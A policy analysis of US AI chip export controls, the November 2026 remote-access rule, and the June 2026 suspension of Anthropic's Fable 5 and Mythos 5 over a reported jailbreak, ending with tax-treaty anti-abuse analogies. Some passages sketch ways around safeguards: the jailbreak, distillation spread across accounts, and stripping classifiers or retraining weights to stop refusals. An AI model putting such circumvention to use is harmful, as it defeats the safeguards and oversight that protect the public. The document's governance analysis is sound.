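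The conditions mostly concerned security. According to the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, a validated operator had to have a record of meeting physical, cyber and personnel security standards, or a credible plan to meet them. It also could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and it had to show a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. The human rights condition is a precedent for making access depend on how a company behaves, even when that behavior has little to do with whether chips reach China. The conditions did not extend to testing models.

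The exception for allied countries also required the recipient to sign a certificate before the first shipment. In it, the recipient promised, among other things, not to rent the chips to companies from outside the allied group for training the most advanced models unless BIS agreed. A supplier could ask C to sign a similar promise about outside testing.

The Diffusion Rule did not have time to work. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says exporters would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025. That same month, after protests from industry and partner governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The ownership trigger stayed in force because, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains, it predated the Diffusion Rule, so exporters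 still needed licences for chips meant for D:5 companies.

The rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. In November 2026 BIS formally removed the tiers, the exception for allied countries, the low-volume allowance and the special programme for validated data centres. It kept the provision that applies US export rules worldwide to certain chips made abroad with US technology. Without that provision, US licensing would have little effect on chips made in Taiwan.

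The Diffusion Rule therefore provides no evidence on whether larger quotas would have persuaded partners to change their laws, but it does show a risk to partners. If P had spent early 2025 pushing a difficult reform through parliament to earn a larger quota, the quota would have been worthless by the end of May.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026 under the title "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this unusual statement as a sign that government departments disagreed about whether to issue it.

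Its main innovation is an end-use control on data centres, in a new section 744.24 of the export regulations. An exporter has to get a licence if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is outside this control.
2. They are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States.
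3. That data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power "to or for" companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
4. The exporter knows this, or is aware that it is very likely.

Licence exceptions are available only if BIS provides them. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, which The Legal 500 takes to mean that BIS is open to granting them. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting the chips than of buying them.

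#### Counting the computing power

The threshold applies to the computing power a data centre provides to D:5 companies, whatever its total capacity. A site with 100,000 chips stays below the threshold if those companies use only 500 of them.

BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system, so operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. A digital connection is enough for sites to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves D:5 companies from the rest.

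Country Group D:5 is broader than the concern that produced the rule, because it includes places such as Haiti and the Central African Republic, which have no known prospect of training a leading model. Katten lists 24 countries in the group, while National Law Review counts 22.

#### Looking through the customer

Suppose a Chinese developer asks a friendly company in P to rent the chips on its behalf. A test that covered only the direct customer would miss this, and the words "to or for" are meant to prevent that. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains in the preamble that these words cover a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. This kind of test is called a *look-through test* because it looks past the direct customer to whoever owns it or benefits from the transaction.

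It is unclear which ownership ties trigger the licence requirement. The requirement refers to the location of a company's headquarters and that of its ultimate parent, but an accompanying note tells exporters to find out about direct or indirect ownership *or control*. Holland & Knight think the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent". Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) goes further and describes the covered customers as including any company that D:5 individuals or entities own or control. If a firm has its headquarters in P but a Chinese investor can appoint its board, it might be covered under Jones Day's description but not under the headquarters and ultimate parent wording. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious exporter will probably treat such a firm as covered.

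#### Silence counts against the data centre

Exporters have a reason not to ask who a data centre's customers are, so the rule requires them to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. The exporter must then either resolve the doubt or get a licence before shipping.

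Other suppliers would probably do best to copy this part of the rule. In an ordinary investigation, officials have to prove what happened inside a foreign building. Here the data centre's operator has to explain what happens there if it wants more chips, so officials don't need access to the building. The weakness is that the operator can submit a plausible but false customer list. Operators who stay silent are penalised under the presumption, but officials would have to discover a convincing lie some other way.

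#### Changes after delivery

A data centre might have no Chinese customers when the chips arrive and sign one up a year later. BIS classifies a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, which needs its authorisation. Whoever holds the chips must get that authorisation, even an operator that had no part in importing them. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that such a change would need authorisation.

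Data centres that were already providing D:5 companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". This threat to refuse later shipments will matter most to operators that plan to expand, and less to those that already have all the chips they want. The Legal 500 points out that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies in time but is still waiting for an answer on day 90.

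The rule makes one exception based on use, which lets data centres provide computing power for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates text, images or code does not qualify. Katten found that the preamble contradicts this exception by giving operators of recommender systems only 90 days before they too need a licence. The firm recommends checking with BIS before relying on the exception.

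#### Five more destinations

The same rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the destination list, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Exporters need a licence for these countries whatever the recipient intends to do. BIS can add other countries to the list, and the United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter files a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. Officials would have a fairly good idea of who has the chips but would learn almost nothing about how they are used.

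When BIS reviews an application for one of the five countries, it will consider the effect on US security and foreign policy, how well the country's export controls work, and how much its government cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia could improve its companies' chances by catching more smugglers, but a law on model testing would not obviously help. The pressure may already be having an effect. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

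The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, also threatened governments directly. According to The Vanguard USA, it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by adding parties to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. The threat concerns the diversion of computing power, not the evasion of safety rules, but a supplier concerned about safety would need the same principle, that a partner's government can be answerable for what it lets companies do on its territory.

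### What the threshold allows

Exceeding the threshold of 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which they are usually sold. With Nvidia's newer B200, 334 chips are enough.

A D:5 company could rent that much capacity without a licence requirement under this control, and the capacity limits how large a model it could train. At 40% of rated speed, the same as C's chips, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 758 of them perform about 3 × 10^17.

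| Size of training run | Time on 758 H100s | Time on C's 20,000 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 operations | A little over a year | About two weeks |
| 10^26 operations | About ten and a half years | A little under five months |

The estimate depends on how the developer trains the model. An H100 can perform twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer that managed to use 8-bit numbers throughout might halve these times. Even then, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than five years, by which time the model would be badly out of date.

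The threshold is low enough to keep D:5 companies from training the very largest models on unlicensed capacity at a single site. It still allows a training run of 10^25 operations, the size at which the EU's AI Act starts to require evaluation, to finish in about a year. It also allows work that takes much less computing power, such as adapting an existing model or running one for customers.

A determined company could rent 750 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator would remain below the threshold if the company used the chips for ten separate projects. But if the company connected all 7,500 chips for one training run, they would reach 10^26 operations in about thirteen months. BIS could then argue that the sites were linked because they shared a workload. However, each operator would see only its own customer, and each exporter only its own data centre, so probably no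 one with a duty to report would know about the link.

For large data centres, the new control in section 744.24 is much stricter than the older ownership trigger, even on BIS's broad reading of the older rule. BIS maintains that chips are "for" a D:5 company if that company buys them or remotely uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. A Chinese customer would have to rent more than 10,000 chips in C's data centre to meet that test, but only 758, less than 4% of the site, to meet the new one. The older test is stricter only for small data centres. For example, a Chinese company that rents 300 of a site's 500 chips has more than half of the capacity but is far below the new threshold.

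### Whether BIS had the power

BIS's authority to regulate exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its earlier guidance on cloud computing reasoned that renting out computing capacity is not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale considers the November rule a significant exception to that guidance and says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of it.

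BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act adds to the doubt. The bill would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' remote use of controlled technology through cloud services. Li (2026) reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill has not become law. Opponents of the rule can argue that BIS would not have wanted this power if it already had it.

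That is some evidence, but agencies sometimes ask for a statute just to avoid a lawsuit. BIS can also argue that section 744.24 regulates hardware, and that renting a chip to a Chinese developer is another use of the chip.

The answer is fairly convincing for new shipments, where an exporter is sending goods abroad and BIS is asking what they are for. It is less convincing for an operator that bought its chips years ago and has exported nothing since. To regulate that operator, BIS has to call a new rental contract a "transfer" of chips, even though the chips have stayed in the same rack. The answer looks even less convincing for the 90-day deadline, because WilmerHale notes that the rule does not say which prohibition the required licences would lift for a data centre.

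BIS also advises companies to report themselves if they violated the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. A company with large Chinese customers now has to decide whether to report conduct that BIS considers a violation but a court might not.

Other supplier states can avoid this dispute by explicitly giving their licensing authority power over remote access before the authority needs it. For a supplier that relies on US law, conditions that a company accepts in exchange for new chips are legally safer than duties imposed on chips the company already has.

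### Company C under the November rule

C's 316 million TPP is 26 times the threshold. That doesn't matter under section 744.24 unless C provides some of this computing power to or for D:5 companies. The control gives these results in five situations:

| What C does | TPP provided to or for D:5 companies | Licence needed under section 744.24? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trains a model above 10^26 operations and releases it untested, with no D:5 customers | None | No |
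| Rents 700 chips to a Chinese company | 11.1 million | No |
| Rents 800 chips to a Chinese company that has outsiders test all its models | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Rents 800 chips to a company in P that trains models for a Chinese one | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Won't tell its chip supplier who its customers are | Unknown | Yes for further shipments, unless the supplier resolves the doubt |

The control depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, regardless of how carefully anyone develops or releases a model. This is not a flaw in a rule meant to keep computing power from rivals.

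However, if C sold its untested model to a Chinese company, BIS might say that C's data centre was providing computing power "for" that company. The preamble covers customers who use a data centre remotely and then provide models to D:5 companies. It is unclear whether the same reasoning applies to an owner that trains on its own chips. Even if it does, an outside test would not remove the licence requirement.

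C may still need a licence because of where P is. If P is on the destination list, C's supplier has to apply before shipping anything, and the reviewing officials could make outside testing a condition. If P is one of the five countries added in November and C's ultimate parent is American, that destination rule requires no licence, so the officials cannot set that condition. They would get a monthly report that 20,000 chips had gone to C.

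If P is not on the list and C has no D:5 customers, the exporter can send all the chips without a licence. The chips would come with a written notice about the authorisation C would need before serving D:5 companies, but C would receive nothing about testing. P's promise would then depend entirely on P's own law, including the free-zone statute that exempts C.

### A use trigger for safety

A supplier could fill this gap by requiring a licence for large-scale training when no binding duty to test applies. It could borrow several parts of the November rule to do so.

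The threshold would have to be different. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, it takes about 7,900 of them, with a combined TPP of about 125 million, to perform 10^26 operations in a year. A threshold at that level, counting all of a data centre's capacity whoever uses it, would cover C and leave out most smaller operators. Developers willing to wait two years could do the same work with half as many chips, so the supplier might want to set the threshold lower.

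The look-through test would also be useful here, because without it C could rent its chips to a sister company in zone Z, let that company train the model, and truthfully report that it had trained nothing itself. The supplier would need to ask who is developing the model as well as who owns the hardware.

The treatment of later changes of use could help most. If untested training above 10^26 operations were a prohibited end use, C would need the supplier's authorisation before starting such a run, regardless of how P had changed its law. The legal objection to calling a change of use a "transfer" would also apply here, perhaps with more force, because Congress has debated remote access by adversaries but not model testing by partner states.

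Exporters would find the new trigger harder to apply. A chip distributor can look up a customer's parent company in a commercial register, but it cannot judge whether a safety test is adequate. It could more reasonably ask whether the data centre's users have a binding duty to test, and obtain a legal opinion that covers the special regimes in P's law. A data centre that could not produce such an opinion would need a licence. The exporter would check C's legal obligations, and officials would judge the quality of the tests.

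A capacity threshold would also cover companies that never train a large model. C might spend all year running existing models for customers, which takes many chips but does not trigger a duty to test before deployment. Requiring such a company to hold a licence is tolerable if officials grant it quickly and attach a condition that applies only if a training run passes 10^26 operations. If every large data centre in every friendly country had to wait months for a licence, the supplier would soon face protests like those that preceded the end of the Diffusion Rule.

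Computing power rented inside the supplier state needs a separate rule. National Law Review points out that chips in an American data centre have not been exported, so section 744.24 as written does not apply to them. If C rented from a data centre in Virginia instead of using its own, the US government would need some other power to require a test. The data-centre operator could require one by contract. Katten already advises operators to ask customers what they will use the chips for, including whether they will train models, and to reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate the service. Katten's advice is meant to keep out D:5 companies, but an operator could use the same clauses to stop a customer that refused an outside test.

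## Restricting access to models that stay on the developer's servers

Company C may not need chips. If it only wants to use a powerful model, it can pay a developer in the supplier state and send requests over the internet. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off C's access at any time.

P's testing duty matters less in this arrangement. The developer trained the model, so the supplier state can require an outside test under its own law, and no exemption in zone Z can remove that requirement. The supplier still has to worry that C might misuse the model, for example to look for weaknesses in other people's computers, and P's rules on the use of AI might not apply in Z.

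### How developers grade access

Each time a customer sends a request, the developer can check which account it came from, decide which version of the model that account may use, screen the request and the answer, and keep a record of both. It can also change any of these steps for one customer without changing them for other customers.

| Tool | What the developer can do with it | Where it falls short |
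| --- | --- | --- |
| Account checks | Tie use to a known customer and cut that customer off | The person typing may be the customer's contractor or client |
| Versions with different safeguards | Give most customers the model without its most dangerous functions | Safeguards block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones |
| Usage logs | Find misuse that only shows up across many requests | The developer often finds it afterwards, and has to store customers' data |
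| Use limited to named bodies | Reserve the least restricted version for organisations it has vetted | Someone has to choose them, and may leave out bodies with a good reason for access |

In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic used all of these tools on one model, which it released under two names. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

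Fable's safeguards include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and block them. Anthropic sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them usually reaches nothing dangerous. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards.

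A developer can't take back the answers its model has already given. A customer can send the model a large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. The developer can look for this pattern in its logs and cap the number of requests, but a customer that spreads its questions over many accounts is harder to spot.

Hosted access could also give the supplier some influence over how C uses its chips. If C released an untested model that it had trained in Z, the supplier could not switch off the 20,000 chips, but it could have developers suspend C's accounts. The suspension would matter less to C if it could rent a similar model elsewhere.

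### When the weights leave the developer

A developer that gives C a copy of the weights loses nearly all of this control. C can run the model without the classifiers, because they are separate programs, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer receives no logs. If the developer later learns of a way around the remaining safeguards, it can offer C an update but can't make C install it. Anthropic, by contrast, trained a new classifier for Fable in about two weeks and applied it to every user at once.

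C could also pass the weights to a sister company on a disk. P's law, with all its exemptions, and whatever contract C had signed would then govern the model's use. A supplier that cares about safety rules should therefore prefer hosted access, even on generous terms.

In an intermediate arrangement, the developer runs the model in a data centre in P but keeps its own staff in charge. The developer can still cut off a customer, but the weights are within reach of P's courts and police, and of local thieves.

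Partners still have a good reason to want the weights. Their own copy would keep working if the supplier changed its mind about access, as the United States did without warning in June 2026.

### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter about the two models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, says the letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered some of Anthropic's employees in the United States.

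Anthropic had no licence and no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut down both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its older models running.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In that account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after it refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable.

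According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. After two weeks of review, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same.

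Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. That is better evidence, though it also comes from Anthropic. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a further report, from a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

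On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). His letter lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. It left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer Fable 5. This makes some sense because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5.

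The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless programming requests.

The European Union's (EU's) cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was not yet using Anthropic's Mythos model when the directive came in June, so the EU lost less than some accounts suggest. Anthropic had told the European Commission around the end of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* shows that the two sides were still negotiating how to make access secure. The directive came before those talks had finished, and the EU then had to negotiate with the White House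 as well as with the company, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the offer.

The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, replied that the models were equally unavailable in the United States and France. That changed on 26 June, when some trusted partners regained access to Mythos. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), so the partial restoration put allies at a disadvantage that the shutdown had not.

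### Whether a query is an export

US law doesn't settle whether a developer exports anything when a person abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, sends a question to its model and gets an answer. If the developer exports nothing, BIS can't use an export licence to attach a safety condition to this access.

Commerce cited two provisions in its June letter. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows it to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, binds only the company that receives it and takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

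Neither provision establishes that a query is an export. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Export law applies best to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Letting a foreign employee in California handle them is plausibly a deemed export. Anthropic's ordinary customers never receive the weights, so this argument covers only some of its staff.

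The argument about answers covers more people. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. A developer also clearly releases an answer when it sends one. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce restricted two entire models without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help someone build. The argument might allow the government to restrict some answers about hacking, but hardly a summary of a contract.

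The government can justify the whole order only if access itself counts as a release. BIS's past statements conflict with that reading. In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which is still a bill, raises the same doubt here as it does about BIS's power over rented chips.

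Commerce could reply that distillation, which copies a model's abilities by querying it systematically, makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories did this to its models. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's human-readable source code from its *object code*, the machine-readable form. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule exempts object code. The comparison is fair but not decisive, since distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code. Even so, distillation takes a great many queries, so it would be a better reason to limit the number of queries than to ban every foreign user.

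Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that its maker has distributed widely. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the argument that users receive no part of the model when they query it, because in that case Anthropic has not distributed the model to them.

The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary queries, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. If another company sues over such an order, the government could again lift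 it long before a judge rules.

The dedicated export classification for model weights does not answer the question either, because it covered only copies of the weights. BIS stopped enforcing the rule that created the classification in May 2025 and, according to Morrison Foerster, has since removed the classification. To stop a developer from sending weights to C, BIS would need some other ground, such as another "is informed" letter or an end-use control. These priorities are strange, because weights have no dedicated control, while the government has used an emergency order against hosted access, which the developer can end within hours.

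As a more orderly approach, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS list models of concern in a holding category for items it has not yet classified, and publish the technical features that put a model there. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. This would not resolve the dispute about queries, which Congress would probably have to settle.

### Who chooses the recipients of new models

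The US government has continued to help decide who gets new models since the directive ended, mostly through requests. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limited release, which it called a short-term step.

Anthropic made its own commitments four days later, promising government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It also said it was coordinating with the government on which domestic and international partners could use Mythos.

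Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to US organisations only. Neither ENISA nor the UK's AI Security Institute received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official quoted in that report described this as the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Practice has been less uniform. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before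 its release.

Little of this is formal. The executive order of 2 June asks companies to submit models for testing for 30 days before general release, but they may decline. Lutnick's list of trusted partners had legal force only while the licence requirement lasted. The September request seems to have no published text or legal basis. The requests still put pressure on developers, who all saw in June how quickly the government could shut a model down. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order did not require approval.

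The international version is even vaguer. Chatham House says there were attempts at the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to renegotiate a scheme giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. The scheme appears to have no agreed text, list of members or test for joining.

No known condition in any of these arrangements concerns a partner's safety rules. Officials and companies have selected recipients by nationality and by how far they trust them, and ENISA's negotiations were about keeping the model secure. The EU has the broadest AI safety law of any US partner, yet ENISA still waited three months for Mythos 5. P would have no particular reason to expect earlier access to a model if it strengthened its testing law or closed the loophole in Z.

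A partner can try to demand access under its own law. IAPP reported that a Commission spokesperson expected to get Mythos, if necessary, once the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers in August 2026. The EU still didn't have Mythos 5.1 in September. The AI Office's powers may be of little use when the developer doesn't offer the model in Europe.

### Designing a better restriction

The government had a serious reason to act quickly in June. Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people, and anyone who found a way past its safeguards could use or share it the same day. A public consultation would have taken months, and publishing the evidence could have helped attackers find the jailbreak. Officials also had to decide before testing had shown whether the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process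 with clear rules and technical evidence.

A supplier could reconcile the two by letting officials suspend a model immediately for a short fixed period. During that time, the officials would have to give the developer their evidence in writing, and independent testers would examine it before any extension. Two weeks might be about right, since Anthropic, Amazon and the government took roughly that long to review the June report.

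Restrictions should apply to organisations, because a developer can check once that C exists, who owns it and what it does. The developer can't easily check the nationality of every person whose request reaches the model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many requests come from customers' own software, including internal tools and automated agents, which may pass on the work of foreign employees or contractors. If developers can't apply a rule selectively, they will shut out everyone, as happened in June.

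Restrictions can also apply to particular functions. If the worry is cyberattacks, C could lose the model's help with finding software flaws but keep its help with translation. Microsoft did something similar when it withdrew certain services from an Israeli military unit. Restricting functions would not have been enough on the first evening in June, because officials believed that the classifiers that separate safe functions from dangerous ones had failed. The government could instead have limited Fable to verified organisations until Anthropic repaired the classifiers. Many ordinary users would still have lost access, but hospitals and software firms in partner states could have kept using the model.

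The supplier could make C's access to the more dangerous functions depend on outside testing of any large model that C trains itself. The developer would put this condition in its contract with C, so a change in Z's rules would not release C from it. If C broke the condition, it would lose access to those functions, but P's other companies would not be affected.

Published criteria would help both partners and developers. Hoefer points out that individual orders gradually become a rule that nobody has debated. Such orders also invite suspicion. The Defense Department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, the Secretary of Defense celebrated the June directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other similarly capable models. This does not prove that officials acted in bad faith, but without criteria they could not easily show that they would have treated another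 company the same way.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks that officials could adapt. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need, and how easily others could find it. Companies should not set the score at which a government intervenes, since they profit from keeping their models available. For partner states, the criteria would also have to specify which safety rules qualify a state for access, and no American document has done this yet.

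Foreign safety institutes and people who defend computer networks need separate treatment. The British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the June directive cut off its access along with everyone else's. Chatham House argues that excluding such bodies weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The White House wants to go first so that it can secure American systems before partners see a new model. That could justify a delay of a few weeks, particularly as a foreign government might use what its testers learn for its own hacking. But it is a poor reason for an open-ended exclusion, because attackers will look for the same flaws in partners' networks.

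A supplier that wants outside tests in P has a further reason to give P's testers access to its models. The testers would have to judge whether C's model is dangerous, and they would do this badly if they had never worked with a model that capable.

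## Writing conditions that stop abuse of special regimes

Tax officials have dealt with partners' exemptions for much longer than AI officials have. Two states sign a tax treaty so that companies trading between them don't pay full tax twice on the same income. The *source state*, where a payment comes from, gives up some of its tax because it expects the *residence state*, where the recipient is based, to tax the income. If the residence state has a special regime that exempts the recipient, the income is taxed little or not at all, and the source state has given up revenue for nothing. A supplier is in a similar position when it ships chips to C and nobody tests C's model.

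American officials negotiate tax treaties from a standard text, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Income Tax Convention* (2016). According to its opening lines, the treaty should relieve double taxation without creating opportunities for non-taxation. An AI supplier could borrow the detailed rules that put this into practice.

### Limiting who may use the treaty

Under a *limitation-on-benefits article*, a company does not qualify for tax treaty relief just by being based in the partner state. The article targets *treaty shopping*, in which an investor from a third country sets up a company in the partner state and routes income through it to get the relief.

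Louie (2016), in *Example of a Limitation on Benefits Article and Accompanying Commentary Drafting*, wrote a version for a United Nations tax committee, based mainly on American practice. Individuals and government bodies qualify automatically. Companies listed on a stock exchange qualify if they have certain local ties. An ordinary private company can qualify by passing two tests:

- Qualified residents of the same state own at least half of it, on at least half the days of a twelve-month period.
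- It pays less than half of its gross income to outsiders in tax-deductible payments.

The second test catches a locally owned company that merely passes its income on to foreigners. Similarly, C could have acceptable owners in P but rent most of its chips to someone else. A supplier that checked only C's owners would miss this.

A company that fails these tests can still get relief on a particular item of income if the income "emanates from, or is incidental to" an active business in the partner state. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Preamble to 2016 U.S. Model Income Tax Convention* (2016) explains that older wording let investors claim relief on income that had little to do with the business they cited. In 2015 the Treasury proposed to stop related companies from combining their activities to pass the test. It then decided that the problem was the loose link between the business and the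 income, and required a closer link instead.

This link may be more useful to an AI supplier than the ownership tests, because it concerns what the recipient does with the benefit. If C got its chips to run medical software for P's hospitals, that business would not justify using the chips to train an untested general-purpose model.

### Testing a company's purpose

A company that meets the numerical tests gets treaty benefits whatever its motives. According to Louie's article, motives matter only if a company fails every other test. The source state's tax authority may still grant such a company benefits if it shows that it has a substantial non-tax connection to the partner state and that obtaining treaty benefits was not one of its principal purposes. The authority must first consult its counterpart in the partner state, and it can put a time limit on the relief.

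The *principal purpose test* excludes companies based on their motives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, promoted it as a remedy for treaty abuse, and a 2016 multilateral convention added it to many existing tax treaties. Under the test, a tax authority can refuse a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining the benefit was one of the principal purposes of an arrangement. The company can still keep the benefit if it establishes that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty's provisions.

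The words "one of" make the test hard to pass, because a company with two good commercial reasons and one tax reason can still fail. The authority also doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. The US Treasury preferred "objective rules that apply on a prospective basis", because subjective standards could create doubt about benefits the two states had already agreed.

### Special tax regimes

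The 2016 US Model also contains provisions aimed at the partner's law. Suppose an American company pays a $100 million royalty to a sister company in a partner state. Without a treaty, the United States would generally withhold 30% of it, or $30 million. A treaty can reduce this to zero, on the assumption that the partner will tax the royalty at its ordinary rate of, say, 25%. If the partner instead taxes royalties at 5% under a special regime, the two states together collect only $5 million.

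The United States can again tax the royalty under its own law if the partner's regime meets the treaty's definition of a *special tax regime* and the payer and recipient are connected, for example because one owns at least half of the other. The same applies to interest and to some fees for guaranteeing another company's debts. The recipient loses the reduced rate on the payment that benefits from the regime, but the treaty stays in force.

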